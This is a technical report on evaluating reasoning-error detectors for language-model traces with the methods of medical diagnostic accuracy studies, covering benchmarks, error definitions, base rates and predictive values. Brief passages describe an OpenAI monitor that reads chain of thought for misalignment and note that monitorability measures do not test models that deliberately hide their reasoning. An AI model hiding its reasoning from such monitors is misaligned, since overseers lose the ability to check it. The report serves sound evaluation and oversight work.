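# Evaluating reasoning-error detectors with the rigour of medical diagnostic accuracy studies

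## What reasoning-error detectors are and how medicine tests a diagnostic test

A reasoning-error detector is a system that reads a language model's written reasoning and reports whether, or where, it contains an error. Language models now routinely write out their reasoning before they answer. To check this text, called a reasoning trace, researchers divide it into steps, the smallest pieces that get their own labels. Checking only the final answer misses some mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models answered 79 difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 contained a false step.

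Developers usually sum up a detector in a single benchmark score. A prospective user needs to know how many of the errors in their own traces it will catch, and how often its flags will be false alarms. Doctors need to know the same things about a blood test or a scan, and medical researchers have spent decades working out what kind of study can measure them.

### The detectors and their uses

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each reasoning step. According to Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, the score usually estimates the probability that the model writing the solution will reach the correct final answer from that point. To get training labels, developers have a model complete a partial solution several times, say 16. If 12 of the completions end in the right answer, the label is 0.75.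 Other PRMs are trained on human judgments of individual steps, such as those in the PRM800K dataset.

PRMs also differ in how they arrive at a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates discriminative PRMs, which output the score directly, from generative PRMs, which first write a critique of the step and then score it. To get a yes-or-no verdict from either kind, an evaluator has to pick a threshold and flag every step that scores below it.

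A critic is a general language model prompted to examine a solution and report errors. It needs no special training and, unlike a detector that outputs only a score, can explain its verdict.

A monitor is a detector that reads traces as a working system produces them, and the term describes this use more than a particular design. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a prompted general model. It inspects each step while the target model is still writing and signals it to stop when a step looks unsafe. The unsafe category covers miscalculations, fallacies and endless loops.

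An early use of PRMs was best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several solutions to one problem, the detector scores them all, and the system returns the one with the best score. Guided search scores partial solutions and drops weak branches before the model finishes them. In reinforcement learning, step scores serve as rewards, so training depends on each step as well as the final answer.

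Detectors can also select cases for human review. *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a secondhand report on llmbase.ai, describes an OpenAI monitor that reads whole conversations, including the reasoning, and passes suspicious ones to staff. The monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests. It checks for misbehaviour rather than reasoning errors, but false alarms waste reviewers' time in both cases.

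### A diagnostic accuracy study in outline

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give a group of patients the test being evaluated (the index test). They then use the best available method (the reference standard) to determine which patients have the disease (the target condition), and count how often the two results agree.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives an example of a study from emergency medicine. The target condition was a blood clot in the deep veins of the leg. The index test was a compression ultrasound performed by emergency clinicians, and the reference standard was an ultrasound of the veins of the whole leg. The researchers enrolled eligible patients consecutively rather than selecting among them. The index test found the clot in 70% of the patients who had one (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out a clot in 89% of those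 who did not (its specificity).

Other studies of the same question, which had not enrolled patients consecutively, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have left out complex patients or ambiguous results. A test can look excellent because of how researchers picked the patients, and published reports often omitted the details that would have let a reader notice. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, treat it as settled that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting. Medicine developed standards for diagnostic studies in response to these problems, including their reporting checklist, STARD, and a separate tool for judging bias, QUADAS-2.

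Most of the design carries over to detectors:

| Medical term | In medicine | For a reasoning-error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The person tested | One step, or one whole trace |
| Intended population | The patients who would get the test in practice | The traces the detector will read in use |
| Target condition | The disease the test should detect | Exactly what the detector should find, such as the first wrong step |
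| Index test | The test under evaluation | The detector, with its prompt and threshold fixed |
| Reference standard | The best available way to establish the disease | The procedure that decides whether an error is really there, usually expert labelling |
| Positive result | The test indicates disease | The detector flags an error |
| Prevalence | The share of the population with the disease | The base rate: the share of steps or traces that contain an error |

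Yeadon and colleagues followed this pattern in their physics study. Their target condition was at least one genuine error anywhere in the trace. For the reference standard, they combined physicists' annotations with a structured debate between two language models, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. By that standard, 107 of the 237 traces contained an error and 130 did not. Eight other language models served as the index tests.

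Yeadon and colleagues found that when the monitors also received the correct answer to the question, certified as correct, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all of the gain in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where a monitor could compare the two answers. The study found no evidence of improvement on traces that reached the right answer through an error. A detector given the correct answer should therefore be defined as a different index test from the same model without it, and only the second resembles a setting where nobody knows the answer yet.

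### The two-by-two table

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. Experts marked the first error in every solution that contained one. The detector has to identify that first wrong step or classify the solution as correct.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder material. It contains 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, that three frontier models of 2025 wrote for recent, mostly open-ended competition problems. Experts labelled every step and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic was valid.

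Pandit and colleagues publish enough detail to rebuild the underlying counts. For OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted as a critic to give a verdict on each step, they are:

| | Step really wrong | Step really right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 flags it** | 614 | 61 | 675 |
| **GPT-5 does not flag it** | 166 | 1,019 | 1,185 |
| **Total** | 780 | 1,080 | 1,860 |

"Really" means according to the reference standard. The 614 are true positives and the 61 false positives, or false alarms. The 166 are false negatives, or missed errors, and the 1,019 are true negatives. All the basic measures of accuracy come from these four cells:

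- Sensitivity is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags: 614/780 = 78.7%.
- Specificity is the share of right steps that it leaves unflagged: 1,019/1,080 = 94.4%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong: 614/675 = 91.0%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged steps that really are right: 1,019/1,185 = 86.0%.
- The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a flag among wrong steps divided by the odds of a flag among right steps: (614/166) ÷ (61/1,019), or about 62.

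Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, which group steps by whether they actually contain an error. The predictive values are calculated along the rows, which group steps by the detector's verdict, the only information a user has. Both predictive values depend on the base rate of errors, which is 42% of steps in this table, and would change in a setting with fewer errors.

Which predictive value matters more depends on the job. A reviewer working through a queue of flagged traces cares about PPV, because it determines how much of the work is wasted. Best-of-N selection draws on whatever the detector lets through, so it lives or dies by NPV. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a version of this for a detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions and never flags a right one. As the number of candidate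 solutions grows, the chance of returning a right one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α),

where p is the share of right solutions among the candidates and α is the share of wrong solutions that the detector accepts. That expression is the negative predictive value under another name. If half the candidates are right and one wrong solution in five slips through, it equals 83%, and sampling more candidates will not raise it any further.

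The diagnostic odds ratio summarises the table in one number. A ratio of 1 means that the detector flags right and wrong steps equally often. *Using the Diagnostic Odds Ratio to Select Patterns*, a clinical data-mining study, recommends it as a familiar measure that does not depend on prevalence. However, detectors with different error rates can have the same ratio. A detector with GPT-5's two rates swapped, flagging 94.4% of wrong steps and clearing 78.7% of right ones, would also have an odds ratio of 62, but on these steps it would raise about 230 false alarms, compared with GPT-5's 61.

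### Names that change meaning between papers

In medicine, a positive result indicates disease, and in this report a positive likewise always means a flagged error. Much of the literature on detectors instead treats a correct step as the positive case, so terms such as "false positive" refer to different cells of the table there.

Hard2Verify uses "true positive rate" for the verifier's accuracy on correct steps, which is the specificity in the table above, and "true negative rate" for the sensitivity. These labels are easy to misread. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a step-level true positive rate of 98.4% on the benchmark, but it passes nearly every step and flags only 10.1% of the wrong ones.

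Papers on PRMs often use "false positive" to mean a wrong step that the model accepts. Agrawal and colleagues use it this way when they report a false-positive rate of 69.3% for a widely used PRM from the Qwen family on PRMBench, another benchmark with step labels. In medicine this would be the false-negative rate, the share of errors missed, and it corresponds to a sensitivity of 30.7%. The same PRM wrongly flags 4.6% of correct steps, which is its false-positive rate in the medical sense. Wang and colleagues use the term in the medical sense, for alarms on correct reasoning, so the "false-positive rates" in the two papers can't be meaningfully compared.

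Medical terms can still be ambiguous, because their meaning depends on whether a paper counts errors or correct answers as positives. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for the fraction of correct answers that a verifier accepts. "Precision" is ambiguous in the same way. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) uses it for the probability of a true error given a monitor's flag, which is PPV. A paper that counts correct answers as positives would use the same word for NPV.

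Once it is clear which class counts as positive, converting to the opposite convention only requires swapping sensitivity with specificity and PPV with NPV. The diagnostic odds ratio and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) stay the same.

The name "F1 score" covers two different formulas. The usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (machine-learning papers say "recall"). A harmonic mean is an average that falls closer to the lower of its two inputs. ProcessBench's "F1" is the harmonic mean of accuracy on erroneous solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so it does not use precision. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula but call it Balanced F1 to avoid confusion. GPT-5's table gives a usual F1 of 84.4% if flagged errors are the positives and 90.0% if correct steps are, while its Balanced F1 is 85.8% under either convention. *Balanced Accuracy*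 (2025) gives another reason to distrust the usual F1 when comparing results across datasets, which is that it shifts with the proportion of positives in the data even if the detector behaves identically on each class.

The first rate in ProcessBench's F1 score, accuracy on erroneous solutions, is also stricter than sensitivity, because a detector that flags the wrong step gets no credit. And since F1 combines two rates, detectors with very different error rates can get the same score. On the benchmark's OlympiadBench problems, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both have an F1 of 46.7%. Llama-3.1 located 35.1% of the first errors and failed to mark 30% of the sound solutions as correct. Llama-3.3 located 31.0% of the first errors but failed to mark only 6% of the sound solutions as correct.

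## State exactly what the detector is supposed to find, and for what use

ProcessBench gives a detector no credit for flagging the wrong step, while Hard2Verify scores its verdict on every step. The same detector can do well on one and badly on the other, and neither result shows whether it "finds reasoning errors", because that phrase is too vague to test. A testable claim has to specify the target condition, the unit that gets a verdict (such as a step or a whole solution), the population of traces, and the detector's role alongside any existing checks.

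Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, put much the same questions to people designing medical studies. They also want researchers to set the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity before collecting any data. Medical studies often don't meet this standard. In a review they cite of 126 published accuracy studies, only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis. Without one, they argue, authors can easily present a diagnostic test as useful when its results don't support that.

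### What counts as an error

In ProcessBench, the target condition is the earliest wrong step, and Zheng and colleagues deliberately leave the later steps unlabelled. If a step gives x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether those later steps are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts the first-error definition for the same reason.

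Pandit and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by counting any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. Omissions also need a rule, because when a proof skips a case, no existing step contains the mistake. Annotators mark the last step instead, so a detector that reasonably flagged the place where the missing case belonged would score one false alarm and one miss.

An older definition, from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), instead judges a step by its potential to lead to the correct answer. They wanted to label steps without paying human annotators, so they had a second model, the completer, finish the solution several times from each step. "Soft estimation" labels the step with the share of completions that reach the correct answer, while "hard estimation" labels it good if at least one does. With four completions per step, the hard labels matched the human labels on 86%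 of 160 steps. Agreement fell with more completions because each one gives the completer another chance to recover from a mistaken step, and a single recovery is enough for that step to be labelled good.

*SCAN* (2025) objects that such labels measure how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct. Both kinds of estimation are still in common use, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

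None of this works well when a model corrects its own earlier mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks, after each step, whether the reasoning contains an *unresolved* error. A step can "break" valid reasoning or "repair" broken reasoning.

This invented example shows how far the labels diverge. A customer buys three notebooks at £4 each and two pens at £1 each, and pays with a £20 note. How much change is due? The solution makes an error in step 2 and recovers from it in step 4. The numbers of correct completions are also invented.

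| Step | First wrong step | Wrong, or rests on a mistake | Correct completions out of 8 | Unresolved error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notebooks: 3 × £4 = £12 | Right | Right | 8 | No |
| 2. Pens: 2 × £1 = £3 | First error | Wrong | 5 | Yes |
| 3. Total: £12 + £3 = £15 | No label | Wrong | 3 | Yes |
| 4. Recheck: pens cost £2, so the total is £14 | No label | Right | 8 | No |
| 5. Change: £20 − £14 = £6 | No label | Right | 8 | No |

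A detector that flags only step 2 scores perfectly on finding the first error, but catches only half of the wrong steps under Hard2Verify's rule. Hard estimation finds no error, because some completion succeeded from every step. Soft estimation with a cut-off at one half puts the only error at step 3, where the addition is correct. The solution has no unresolved error by the end, although ProcessBench and Hard2Verify would both class it as erroneous. The unresolved-error definition probably suits a monitor meant to keep wrong conclusions from users, but it would leave out too many errors for a study of how often models make mistakes.

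The choice can also change which detector looks better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared a PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with sampled labels with one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples. The PRM trained on sampled labels was slightly more accurate at picking the best of eight solutions (65.9% against 64.9%). On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels had the higher average F1 score (56.5% against 40.1%).

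The one-point lead is weak evidence that sampled labels are better for selection, especially since a simple majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-N tests reward a correct final answer however the model reached it, so a PRM is not penalised for giving high scores to bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Best-of-N results alone therefore don't show that a detector finds wrong steps.

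### Wrong, unreadable and incomplete reasoning

A trace can be hard to follow, or leave out half the argument, without stating anything false. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces two measures, each scored from 0 to 4 by a language model. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. *Coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to arrive at the output.

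Their prompt for the scoring model illustrates legibility and coverage with a right triangle whose legs are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it skips the derivation. In another trace, the model correctly derives 5, then declares this wrong, applies a fictitious "Newton's law of triangles" and calculates 2.92, but still answers 5. This trace scores 4 on both measures, although an annotator looking for wrong steps would flag it immediately.

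Emmons and colleagues intend this, and state that legibility does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. They also score only traces that end in a correct answer, to keep the model's ability at the task from affecting the result. The five models they tested averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage, but these scores are almost no guide to how many errors the traces contained. They also note that the measures do not test models that deliberately hide their reasoning and may be too generous outside benchmark tasks, and that the scoring model's own ability affects which steps it lets a trace skip.

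Incompleteness and error overlap. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, and Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a conclusion that lacks sufficient support. Anyone making a claim about a detector should therefore state whether gaps in the argument count as errors. They should also state how they handle traces that the annotators cannot follow, since calling these correct or erroneous would be a guess.

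### Steps, solutions and locations

Pandit and colleagues evaluated GPT-5 on the same 200 solutions at three units. The results were:

| What the verdict is about | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 78.7% | 94.4% | 86.5% |
| The whole solution | 93.7% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| Location of the first error | 62.7% (exact step) | 78.6% | 70.6% |

For the whole-solution verdict, a solution counts as flagged if GPT-5 flags any of its steps. This raises sensitivity, because a flag on any step of a flawed solution counts, even if that step is correct, and lowers specificity, because a false alarm on any step is enough to flag a solution with no errors. Locating the first error is harder because only a flag on that exact step counts.

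The base rate also depends on whether the unit is a step or a whole solution. Errors affect 42% of the steps, but the published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions, or 79%, contain at least one error.

Some of the drop to 70.6% comes from the wording of the task. For that figure, Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the number of the first wrong step. When they instead took the first error from its step-by-step verdicts, balanced accuracy rose to 76.7%. The same change raised the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5% to 66.1%. With the direct prompt, Gemini was well behind OpenAI's o4-mini at locating the first error (52.5% against 67.3%), but it was well ahead at judging individual steps (83.4% against 74.9%). We therefore can't say which of the two is the better detector without specifying the unit and the prompt.

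Even "a step" needs a definition. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put a paragraph break after every fragment while others packed several logical moves into one paragraph, so they had a language model re-divide the solutions into more even steps before annotation. A false-alarm rate of 2% per step produces far more false alarms per solution if the steps are single lines than if they are whole paragraphs.

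### From step accuracy to solution accuracy

Suppose a detector has a specificity of *s* on each step, its mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to flag the whole solution. The chance that it wrongly flags a clean solution of *n* steps is

1 − sⁿ.

With a specificity of 98% per step, the detector flags 18% of clean 10-step solutions and 45% of clean 30-step solutions. To flag only 5% of clean 30-step solutions, it would need a specificity of about 99.8% per step.

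The same arithmetic inflates sensitivity when it is measured per solution. Suppose a detector catches half of all wrong steps and has 98% specificity per step. It will flag a 10-step solution with one wrong step 58% of the time, because it sometimes misses the real error but raises a false alarm on another step. This may not matter to a user who only needs to know which solutions to reread, but it will matter to someone who wants the error explained.

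Medical researchers meet this problem when they combine several tests. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which makes recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies, describes an "OR" rule, under which the diagnosis is positive if any test is positive. Detectors that output scores can apply the same rule implicitly. In *Math-Shepherd*, a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so one step below the threshold flags the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores, which also gives longer solutions lower scores. For example, thirty steps that each score 0.98 give a product of 0.55.

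Assuming that false alarms on different steps are independent is usually a mistake. A detector that misinterprets the notation in a problem will probably flag several correct steps in the same solution, so its false alarms cluster in a few solutions. In the extreme case, it flags every step in 2% of the clean solutions and none in the others, and the false-alarm rate per solution is 2% regardless of solution length.

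GPT-5's results suggest that its false alarms cluster within solutions. It cleared 94.35% of correct steps, and solutions average 9.3 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 58% of clean solutions would get through without a flag. The actual figure was 86% (36 of 42). But clean solutions may be shorter than average, or GPT-5 may raise many of its false alarms on sound steps that follow a real error in flawed solutions. The sample of 42 is also small. Anyone who needs a rate per solution should measure it on whole solutions, because estimates from step figures can be this far off.

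Errors also cluster within solutions. Under Hard2Verify's rule, one early slip can make most of the later steps count as wrong, and its 780 wrong steps come from 158 solutions, about five in each. A detector that spots the slip and follows its consequences is therefore credited with several successes for finding one error. Clustering also means that 1,860 steps provide less information than 1,860 unrelated cases would, which affects how large a study needs to be.

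### The detector's role

Korevaar and colleagues distinguish several roles for a medical test, three of which apply directly to reasoning-error detectors. A *triage* test comes before an existing test and determines who gets it. A *replacement* takes the existing test's place. An *add-on* comes after the existing test to make the whole process more accurate. For a reasoning-error detector, the existing test is often a human reviewer. The detector might select which traces the reviewer reads, replace the reviewer, or recheck traces the reviewer has passed.

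A replacement should normally match the existing check on both sensitivity and specificity. An add-on generally needs higher specificity than a triage test, because its false alarms go through less checking before they have consequences. A triage test can be weak on one of the two measures. In an example from Korevaar and colleagues, a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity misses one sick patient in a thousand and still spares 30% of healthy patients further testing.

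That advice depends on having enough capacity to follow up every positive result. *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained* (Bouttell and Hawkins, 2021) modelled rapid COVID-19 tests as a filter before laboratory testing, with 5% of people infected. The first test had 50% sensitivity and 95.9% specificity, and a hypothetical second test had 95.9% sensitivity and 50% specificity. With unlimited laboratory capacity, the first test missed half of the infections and the second missed about 4%. But if the laboratory could run only 1,000 tests, it would find about 391 infections using the first test as a filter, 92 using the second, and 50 with no filter.

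The same reasoning applies to a team that can read only a small fraction of its traces. A filter that misses half the errors may still multiply the number the team finds, provided there are plenty of traces to choose from. In the COVID-19 model, the high-specificity filter had to screen about 15,600 people to fill the 1,000 laboratory places. But if the team now reads every trace and plans to skip those the detector doesn't flag, missing half the errors would be a serious loss.

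### Writing the claim down

Acceptable error rates should follow from the consequences of each mistake. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for deciding which children with sore throats need antibiotics. About 35 in every 100 had a bacterial infection. The researchers wanted to treat at least 85% of these, or about 30 children, while giving antibiotics to no more than 40 in total. That allowed 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the other 65 children, so the minimum specificity was about 85%. None of the rules passed, although one had estimates above both minimums, because its confidence intervals extended below them.

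A team checking solutions can do the same calculation. Suppose it receives 100 solutions a day, expects 20 to be flawed, and has time to read 30. To catch 18 of the flawed ones, it can read at most 12 false alarms from the 80 correct solutions. The detector then needs 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity per solution. If each solution has 30 steps and false alarms are independent across steps, that specificity would require about 99.5% per step.

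A general template for the claim is:

> When *a detector with a fixed version, prompt, threshold and inputs* is run on *traces from a named source on named tasks*, it flags at least *X%* of the *steps or solutions* that contain *the target condition* and at most *Y%* of those that do not, according to *the reference standard*. It will act as *a first filter for, a replacement for, or an addition to* *the existing check*. The study supports the claim only if the confidence intervals for both rates stay within these limits.

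For the team above, this might become:

> Detector D reads Model M's solutions to undergraduate physics problems, using a fixed model version, prompt and threshold and without access to the answers. It flags at least 90% of the solutions that end with an unresolved error and at most 15% of the others. Two physicists who have not seen the detector's verdicts decide which solutions end with an unresolved error. The detector will act as a first filter for human review, and staff will read only the solutions it flags. The study supports the accuracy claim only if the whole confidence interval for each rate is within its limit.

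## Work out what a flag means at the real error rate

Because PPV depends on the base rate, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

### One detector in two settings

Suppose a hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for whole solutions. On ProcessBench, where 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions contain an error, 94% of its flags would be right. If a team ran it on 10,000 traces from a system that makes an error in 2% of them, it would still catch 90% of the errors, or 180 of 200, but it would also flag 10% of the 9,800 error-free traces, or 980.

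| | ProcessBench | System with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with an error | 2,221 of 3,400 (65%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
| Errors flagged | 1,999 | 180 |
| False alarms | 118 | 980 |
| PPV | 94.4% | 15.5% |
| NPV | 82.7% | 99.8% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results for any base rate π, with Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

NPV = Sp × (1 − π) / [Sp × (1 − π) + (1 − Se) × π]

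In the first formula, the numerator is the share of all traces that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

A PPV of 15.5% is too low for a system that automatically rejects flagged traces, since it would discard 980 good traces to remove 180 bad ones. It may be acceptable for a team that reads the flagged traces, because they would find an error in about one trace in six, compared with one in 50 if they picked traces at random. The NPV of 99.8% is high partly because errors are rare, and a detector that never flagged anything would still have an NPV of 98%.

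The same calculation applies to medical tests. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* works through a test for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a population where 8.4% of people have it. Of every 254 positive results, 188 are false.

### Likelihood ratios

The calculation is easier with odds. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by the positive likelihood ratio (LR+), which is how many times more often the detector flags a trace with an error than one without. The absence of a flag multiplies them by the negative likelihood ratio (LR−):

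LR+ = Se / (1 − Sp)

LR− = (1 − Se) / Sp

The invented detector has an LR+ of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a flag raises the odds of an error from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of 9/58, or 15.5%. Its LR− is 1/9, so without a flag the odds fall to 1:441, a probability of about 0.2%.

*Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of the statistics, calls an LR+ between 5 and 10 strong evidence and one above 10 convincing. By that standard the detector's flags are strong evidence, yet at a 2% base rate most of them are wrong. Such rules of thumb work better when the doctor already suspects the disease. If the probability of disease is 50% before the test, a positive result with an LR+ of 9 raises it to 90%.

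A team can also start from the PPV it needs and work backwards:

required LR+ = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − π) / π]

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to tools that predict rare violence. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs an LR+ of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. At 2%, it needs at least 49 for half its flags to be right and 441 for nine in ten. A detector with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of 98.2% to reach an LR+ of 49 and 99.8% to reach 441.

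When errors are rare, almost all the room to improve PPV is in specificity. At a 2% base rate, raising the invented detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts its PPV from 15.5% to only 16.9%, whereas raising its specificity from 90% to 99% lifts it to 64.7%.

### Where ProcessBench's error share comes from

ProcessBench's 65% error rate depends largely on how Zheng and colleagues selected the solutions, so it doesn't estimate how often models make mistakes. They deliberately picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 1,700 of each. All the solutions with wrong answers count as erroneous, since the team discarded the few in which annotators found no mistake. The selection therefore made half of the benchmark erroneous, and the annotators also found errors in 521 of the solutions with right answers.

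This is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity and specificity, because it supplies plenty of cases for both. But the PPV on such a sample is a poor guide to the PPV anywhere else.

A better guess at a model's error share combines its accuracy with the rate of hidden errors. If a model gets a share *a* of its final answers right, and a share *h* of those right answers rest on faulty reasoning, the error share is

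(1 − a) + a × h.

On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, *h* was 3.5%. At that rate, a model that answers 95% of such problems correctly would have an error share of about 8.3%, compared with 52% in that part of the benchmark. The invented detector's PPV would fall from 91% to 45%. The 3.5% comes from the open models that wrote the benchmark's solutions. A newer model might have a different rate, so a team should measure its own if it can.

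### Why the F1 score hides the problem

ProcessBench's F1 doesn't depend on the base rate, because neither of the two rates it combines does. If its flags mark the right steps, the hypothetical detector scores 90% whether its PPV is 94% or 15.5%.

At a low base rate, two detectors with the same F1 can have very different PPVs. Here are two more invented ones:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | PPV on ProcessBench | PPV at 2% errors |
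|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99.0% | 82.5% | 90% | 91% | 10% |
| Detector B | 82.5% | 99.0% | 90% | 99% | 63% |

Balanced accuracy and the diagnostic odds ratio don't distinguish them either. Publishing sensitivity and specificity separately would solve this, because readers could then use their own base rate.

Some evaluations report a rate among flags, sometimes under a misleading name. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests systems that look for problems in scientific papers, and its "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's flags on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. This rate can rise even when the number of false flags falls. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. The rate also varied by type of flag. Across the frontier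 systems, the panel rejected 67% of the mathematics flags on machine-learning papers and 30% of those on astrophysics papers, but only 3% of flags about general issues.

### Carrying precision from one setting to another

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured what happens when someone validates a detector in one setting and assumes that its precision, or PPV, will hold in another. Their example comes from finance. The detector scans futures prices for the sudden moves that follow US economic announcements. Because official calendars record when the announcements took place, they could check every detection. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate times:

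| Pool | Candidates | Base rate | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision in the first two pools gives a forecast of 95.5% for the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, and Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. This slightly overstates how well the rule forecasts, because the prediction used the detector's sensitivity in the third pool, about 66%. With the average sensitivity from the first two pools, the rule would predict about 20%, still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

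A bug in the detector, a missing scaling factor, made it flag about 36% of ordinary price windows. Validation on the Federal Reserve dates could not have exposed this, because every candidate there was a real announcement and a false alarm was impossible. In a simulation with a 2% base rate, the faulty detector had a precision of 5.3%, while a version with corrected scaling and a threshold that looks about as strict had a precision of 88.2%.

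Huang and colleagues want anyone who publishes a dataset built by a detector to report five quantities: the base rate, the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate, the share of detections that are false, and the average size of the false detections relative to the true ones. The last has no obvious counterpart for a yes-or-no error flag, but the other four carry over. Their protocol also requires validating the detector in the pool where it will run, and forbids reusing a precision figure from a pool with a different base rate. It recommends using official records instead of detections where they exist, working out how often the detector would fire on pure noise, and checking, before comparing methods, that perfect labels would produce a detectable difference. The study covers one kind of detector and one financial instrument, so its percentages apply only there, but Bayes' rule holds for any detector.

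*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel to reasoning errors. Its detector looks for mistakes in the reference answers of benchmarks that test models on writing database queries. In a random sample, 68 of 200 answers were wrong, and the detector's precision was 81%. Adding known errors from another source brought the total to 166 wrong answers out of 298, and precision rose to 91%. Both sets contained the same 132 correct answers and produced the same 15 false alarms, so precision rose only because there were more errors to find.

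Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one set of cases to another, and then applying Bayes' rule with the old rates will give the wrong result.

### Estimating the error rate from the flags

All this requires the base rate, which a team often doesn't know. It does know what share of traces the detector flags. That share is made up of caught errors and false alarms:

flagged share = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

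Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the system with 2% errors, the invented detector flags 11.6% of traces. The corrected estimate of the error rate is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016/0.8 = 2.0%, which matches the true rate. Without the correction, the team would think errors were almost six times as common as they are.

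But if specificity is really 89%, the estimate drops to 0.006/0.79 = 0.8%, and the PPV to about 6%. At 88%, the estimated error rate is below zero. Few evaluations could detect the difference of one or two percentage points in specificity that causes these changes.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags traces with and without errors equally often, in which case the formula breaks down. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates:

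variance = [f(1 − f)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J²

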